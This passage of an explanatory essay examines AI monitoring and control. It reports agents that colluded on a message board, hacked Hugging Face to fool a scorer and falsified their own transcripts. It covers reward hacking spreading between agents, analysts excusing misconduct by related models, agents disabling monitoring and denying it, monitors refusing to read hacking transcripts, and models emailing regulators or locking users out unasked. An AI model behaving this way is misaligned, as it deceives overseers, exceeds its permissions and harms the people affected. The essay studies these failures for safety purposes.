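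Rejecting models is expensive, though. Only 18% of models pass MacDermott's test, so a developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes. A company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to make small adjustments until it passes, which brings back the pressure that rejection was meant to avoid.

Developers can compromise by training against some monitors and keeping others to check the result. Nanda suggests training against a fixed probe, then building a new one to check the finished model. Nanda worries more about retraining the probe as the model trains, since this might teach the model to represent information in ways that no probe can detect. The compromise only works if the monitors make different mistakes, and another commenter on the scheming post doubts that developers have enough independent monitors yet.

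The case for using a monitor's signal in training seems strongest for common misconduct that people can also check by other means, such as code that only appears to work. If the flags stop, the developer can then find out whether the misconduct has stopped too. For rare and dangerous misconduct, the monitor may be the only way to find cases, and giving up that ability without a good replacement would be reckless.

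### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face, largely to satisfy a scorer they believed was reading their transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but some of those given impossible tasks found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board.

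| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym |
| 8 July | Agents set up the message board in the evening; more than 50 join within a few hours |
| 9–10 July | Agents organise large joint projects to fool the scorer; some begin trying to get into Hugging Face |
| 11 July | About 700 agents join the attack and gain control of some Hugging Face servers |
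| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, including those of the main organisers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |

About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a way to produce the required proof for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the proof. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully immediately.

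The agents spent days trying to make their results look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand quickly joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

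At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR analysed showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. These falsifications were all small tests, and METR saw no sign that an agent had used the method to disguise a whole attempt. The true number may be higher, because METR relied heavily on AI models to search the transcripts, and the models missed some cases.

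The agents reasoned about how to fool the automated scorer, but METR found no case in which they mentioned fooling people. They also showed no sign of trying to disguise their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR's best guess is that the agents had learned they didn't need to hide their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, this is good evidence for keeping chains of thought out of training. The reasoning was frank enough for investigators to learn why the agents acted as they did, even where the record of their actions was false.

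This was a test, so the scores weren't changing the agents' weights at the time. METR didn't investigate how earlier training had produced the behaviour. It also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its report doesn't show how well the company's monitoring worked. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had disabled parts of an internal system for monitoring misbehaviour, according to Rao (2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). ABC News (2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*) adds that one agent later denied it.

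### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also change their behaviour without training when they see what a scorer accepted from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

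When working alone, 7% of these agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's code. Software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence telling agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

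Rejecting a cheat helped less than one might hope.

| What the agents saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw its decisions went on to cheat, several times the rate among agents working alone. The record showed agents whether a cheat had been accepted, but it also contained working code for a test that they couldn't pass honestly. The last row comes from a separate experiment, so it doesn't prove that a reviewer works better than an audit.

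The cheating carried over to new problems in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%, which suggests that starting a new conversation removes most of the effect.

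Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the code was labelled. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterwards. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after seeing a warning alongside an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so when it was labelled as accepted. A monitor that flags a cheat a day later may therefore be too late to stop other agents copying it.

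Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one model's good result doesn't mean a company's models are generally resistant.

These experiments give strong evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating, because Vaid changed only what agents saw. They are weaker evidence of how much cheating spreads in real work, because most real tasks have an honest solution that passes and because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would stop many cheats from being labelled as successes. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested whether that stops the spread.

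## AI models that excuse other models, and AI models that report misconduct unasked

METR's account of the Hugging Face incident relies largely on what AI models found when they read the agents' transcripts, and those models sometimes judged the agents too leniently. AI models can also make the opposite mistake and report someone for misconduct when nobody asked them to look for it.

### The investigators' AI analysts

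Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the amount of text to 10,000 novels. Reading that many novels full-time would take about 30 years at six hours each.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents divided the work among further agents and wrote well over a thousand pages. OpenAI provided the computing, worth $400,000, for free. GPT-5.6 Sol was not a neutral choice, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The other attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators couldn't question because OpenAI had shut off access to it after the incident.

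METR found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from "the board" and may have believed that the repository's owner had also agreed. The board was the unauthorised message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti likens this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

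The analysts also made errors unrelated to leniency. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified their own records, and only a later search specifically for tampering found it. The share of agents counted as interested in tampering rose from 20% to about 50% under looser definitions that included other kinds of tampering.

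METR saw no sign that an analyst had lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. Reading hundreds of transcripts about such cooperation might also have put the idea of collusion in an analyst's context.

The investigators used the analysts anyway because the work was too much to finish in the available time without them. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The investigators think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but the work would have taken that person 30 years.

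Some of the analysts' work was much easier to trust because the investigators could check it against known answers. The analysts helped to build software that estimated when each action in a transcript took place. The investigators tested it by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and found a median error of 12 seconds. One estimate was about nine hours off, and the test favoured stretches where known times were close together. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions as another check. A charitable analyst does the most damage when judging whether an agent meant to deceive anyone, and the investigators had no known answers to check those judgments against.

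### Do models favour their own kind?

GPT-5.6 Sol may have been lenient with the agents because they were OpenAI models too, or because a model adopts the viewpoint of any agent whose reasoning it reads at length. METR's experience doesn't show which, because nobody gave the same transcripts to an equally capable model from another company and compared the results. Hall and Thompson treat same-company bias as an open question and have only begun to study it.

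Most of the controlled evidence comes from models judging the quality of answers. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had AI judges choose between pairs of chatbot replies, then compared their choices with human preferences. GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers thought their data were too limited to determine whether the bias was real.

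In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng trained models to recognise their own writing better, and found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 using questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. Much of the preference was justified, but models also favoured their own answers when those answers were wrong. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they favoured their own answers more strongly. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced the problem.

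A monitor can be lenient without favouritism if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree about 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did highly accurate models from different companies. A monitor from a rival company may therefore be less independent than it looks.

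None of these experiments measured whether a model excuses sabotage by a related model. Preferring one's own summary is very different from overlooking a deleted database, so the effect sizes shouldn't be applied to monitoring. I think the shared errors are more relevant, because a monitor that misreads an instruction in the same way as the agent will mark the instruction as followed.

### Hearing the agent's explanation

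An auditor can also start with the right verdict and give it up. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases about purchasing, system access and AI model approval. In each case, one model made a decision that its evidence didn't quite support, and a second model audited that decision. In one, the first model decided to approve an AI system that had done poorly for small-business customers, although the policy required disclosing or fixing that weakness. The auditor noticed the gap. The first model then conceded the point, offered to disclose the weakness and suggested follow-up testing.

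In 12% of cases, an explanation like this, with no new evidence, changed the auditor's verdict from suspicion to approval. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation as evidence cut this rate to 4%. When the first model could not reply, the auditor did not wrongly approve any of 25 cases. This last comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because an auditor with a true error rate of 12% would still have about a 4% chance of making no errors in 25 cases.

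The experiment didn't test whether auditors are more lenient toward models from their own family, but it offers a plausible explanation for what METR saw. A transcript with a full chain of thought contains the agent's justifications for everything it did, and an analyst reads them repeatedly. The earlier finding that monitors sometimes do worse when they read all of an agent's reasoning is consistent with this explanation.

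Strange Loop Canon proposes a rule for such audits. If the auditor objects that some required fact is unsupported, it may approve the decision only after receiving evidence of that fact or explaining why the fact wasn't needed. Strange Loop Canon concedes that this may be too strict, because a good explanation sometimes shows that the existing evidence was enough. For AI agents, I think the strictness is usually worth it. The agent that deleted production logs could explain why that was sensible, but only a message from the user would show that it had permission.

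### A strong relative or a weaker outsider

A developer's best monitor is often a model from the same family as the agent it watches. Suppose such a monitor catches 90% of ordinary misconduct but only 20% of misconduct in a blind spot it shares with the agent, while a weaker model from another company catches 70% of both kinds. These figures are invented to illustrate the choice between monitors.

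| Share of misconduct in the shared blind spot | Caught by the strong relative | Caught by the weaker outsider | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 70% | 97% |
| 20% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 40% | 62% | 70% | 89% |

The strong relative is the better choice until the blind spot covers about 29% of misconduct. Running both monitors is better still, though the last column assumes that their remaining misses are unrelated. Reviewers would also receive both monitors' false alarms, which would cover 2% of innocent transcripts if each monitor flagged a different 1%.

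Nobody knows the share in the first column, and it probably varies with the kind of misconduct. Careless deletions should rarely fall in the blind spot, but deliberate collusion would almost by definition, because the monitor recognises the misconduct and chooses not to report it.

Critics raised this objection with OpenAI's monitoring team in March 2026, asking why a scheming model would report a copy of itself. The team agreed that it needed to watch for collusion and measure it. But it defended relying mainly on its strongest models, partly because most of the misconduct it saw came from an obsession with completing the task. This implies a reasonable argument, that a model obsessed with finishing its task should try hard at monitoring when monitoring is the task.

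The Hugging Face incident weakens that argument somewhat. METR's analysts classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and judged that 21 were partly trying to help their peers or the group. METR didn't check these classifications carefully. The agents also shared a goal, which a monitor and the agent it reads normally wouldn't. So models might still monitor each other honestly even if they help each other cheat. OpenAI's practice of adding older models gives some protection, but models from one company tend to share training data and methods, and developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

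### Monitors that refuse to read

Some models won't review misconduct at all, as Hall and Thompson found with two Claude models. METR had a similar problem when filters meant to stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping hackers interfered with its analysis of a hack. OpenAI gave the investigators access without those filters, and METR describes that access as crucial. An outside auditor without it would have had to use a different model.

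Monitors probably refuse most often on the transcripts that most need checking, because a transcript of a break-in looks a lot like a request for help with one. If a monitor catches 90% of the misconduct in the transcripts it reads but refuses to read 20% of the transcripts that contain misconduct, its overall recall is 72%. A developer could count every refusal as a flag, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with blocked requests, but then flags on innocent security work would overwhelm the reviewers. Passing refused transcripts to a second model that will read them seems better, even if that model is weaker. Published recall figures should count refused transcripts that contain misconduct as misses unless a person or another model reads them.

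### Claude Opus 4 and the drug trial

The opposite error became widely known in May 2025, when Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model was working as an agent in a drug company and found evidence that staff planned to falsify safety data from a clinical trial. Without being asked to report anything, it emailed US regulators and copied in a news organisation. In other tests, it locked users out of computer systems.

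In the tests, the model encountered apparently serious wrongdoing, had access to tools such as email, and was told to act boldly or take initiative. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic described the model's reporting in a social media post, which caused an outcry. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* attributes most of the outrage to people who misunderstood how unusual the test conditions were. Anthropic thought such reporting was perhaps appropriate in principle, but warned that it could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information along with instructions like those in the tests.

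Other companies' models behaved much as Claude did. The programmer Willison writes that the developer Theo Browne built a benchmark called SnitchBench to test them in the same way. Willison also ran a version of the experiment, and Dubach quotes the conclusion that "they pretty much all will" report apparent fraud if they have the evidence and an email tool.

### What makes a model report

SnitchBench shows that many models can be led to report, but says little about what they would do in an ordinary job. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues addressed this later in 2025 in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, using a more varied set of staged misconduct. Reporting rates differed widely between model families. Within a model, they depended on the setting:

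- telling the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially
- giving it a more complicated task lowered the rate
- giving it more tools and a detailed workflow to follow also lowered the rate.

The last two results suggest that models report partly because the test gives them little else to do. An agent given only a folder of incriminating memos, with email as its only useful tool, may treat reporting as the task. A busy agent in a real company has plenty of other work. The researchers also checked whether the models suspected a test and found less suspicion than in comparable earlier work, which makes the results more believable.

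It is harder to determine how often models accuse the innocent, because most of these scenarios are written so that someone is guilty. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's October 2025 tests with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test others in simulated situations. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models were responding more to the pattern of the story than to any harm.

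METR's lenient analysts may have had a similar weakness. A transcript narrated by a busy, cooperative agent suggests a story about teamwork, much as a folder of secretive memos suggests one about a cover-up. If models follow the story in both cases, making them more suspicious in general would replace one error with the other. It would be more useful to make them ask what the evidence establishes, regardless of who presents it.

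### The case for letting models report

People inside an organisation often expose its misconduct. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found in 2010 that employees exposed about 17% of the detected frauds they studied at large US companies, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the securities regulator. If AI agents replace the people who would have noticed misconduct, and never report what they see, less of it will be exposed from the inside.

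AI developers have the same problem with their own agents. According to METR, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store by 26 June 2026 and were leaving each other messages there. OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, the day after the agents' heavy use of the system caused an outage. If one agent had honestly reported the activity on 26 June, the company would have been warned nine days earlier.

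Outsiders sometimes find such activity first. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes researchers who found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it, and they were using the wiki to share answers.

Agents seldom report misconduct unasked. METR searched the Hugging Face transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of them did. One agent refused to take part in the attack because it thought the activity was malicious, but it didn't tell anyone at OpenAI. Others posted their concerns on the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

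### The case against

An agent usually sees only part of what is going on. A memo telling staff to remove patients from a trial's results looks like fraud, but the company may have found that those patients were entered twice and already told the regulator. A human employee could ask a colleague about the memo. An agent that has read forty files and has no memory of last month is in a much worse position to judge, and it may not know which files it hasn't seen.

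Somebody could also plant evidence. If people know that a company's AI agent emails the authorities when it finds signs of fraud, anyone who can get it to read a document can try to start an investigation. Even a truthful report can do harm, because it may send patients' records or trade secrets to people who have no right to them, and the company can't take the email back.

Errors that would be tolerable in one employee become serious when millions of copies of a model make them. Suppose one in 10,000 business tasks contains evidence of real fraud, and that a model reports half of these and 0.1% of innocent tasks. A million tasks would then produce 50 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. The false reports would also be correlated. If a model misunderstands a lawful accounting practice, it might report every company that follows the practice, and the authorities could mistake a thousand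 reports based on the same error for independent evidence.

These objections apply mainly to reports that go outside the organisation. An agent that stops work and tells its user what looks wrong risks much less, because the user can supply the missing context. This doesn't help if the user is committing the fraud, and a company might ignore its agents' reports as easily as it ignores its employees'. But models have readily reported harmless conduct, so I think the case against unprompted outside reports is clearly stronger for now.

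Developers have reached a similar view. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation could be justified in principle once a model has exhausted its other options. But it tells Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise concerns or decline to continue. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says a model must not adopt whistleblowing or vigilantism as a goal of its own.

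These rules apply to the models but not to the companies that run them. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer a user to the police if human reviewers decided there was an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In such cases, a person makes the accusation and can look for an innocent explanation first.

### Hotlines for AI agents

Agents that try to report something need somewhere to send it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposed incident reporting systems for people and for agents that deal with other agents. It also proposed ways to undo an agent's actions after something goes wrong.

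Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported in September that, after a series of incidents, two new hotlines were inviting AI agents to report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, runs a hotline for AIs. In an online profile, Greenblatt directs AIs to the hotline, asks people not to use it and lists public encryption keys. An agent can encrypt a message with these keys so that only Greenblatt can read it, and can guard against an impostor by comparing copies of the keys published in different places.

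The keys don't establish who sent a report or whether it is true. A person could pose as an agent, and an agent could be mistaken or have its own reasons for writing. The security expert Bruce Schneier has already received unsolicited emails of this sort, which he describes in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* as "vaguely coherent". One sender introduces itself as an autonomous copy of Claude with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. A sender with a money-making task might well exaggerate a security problem, and the recipient can't easily tell.

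Whoever runs a hotline needs evidence beyond the sender's word to check a report. If the report gives the location of a public message board like the German wiki, anyone can check it by reading the posts. If it describes something inside a company, the company holds the transcripts and may be the only one able to confirm it. It is too early to judge the hotlines by their results, and a low number of reports could mean that agents rarely see misconduct or that they rarely report it.

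The Hugging Face transcripts suggest the second explanation is plausible. In the few cases where an agent thought of alerting someone, METR's analysts found two main reasons it didn't. Some agents couldn't see an easy way to reach a person, and others decided that reporting wasn't their task. A hotline might help the first group but not the second, and an agent properly cut off from the internet can't reach an outside hotline anyway.

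A developer could address both reasons by giving its agents an internal reporting channel and telling them that using it is part of the job. Clear instructions can work, since Claude Opus 5.5 always reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. But other models did far worse, and reporting a broken test is much easier than reporting a colleague. Still, an internal report goes to someone who can check it against the transcript before anyone outside hears the accusation.
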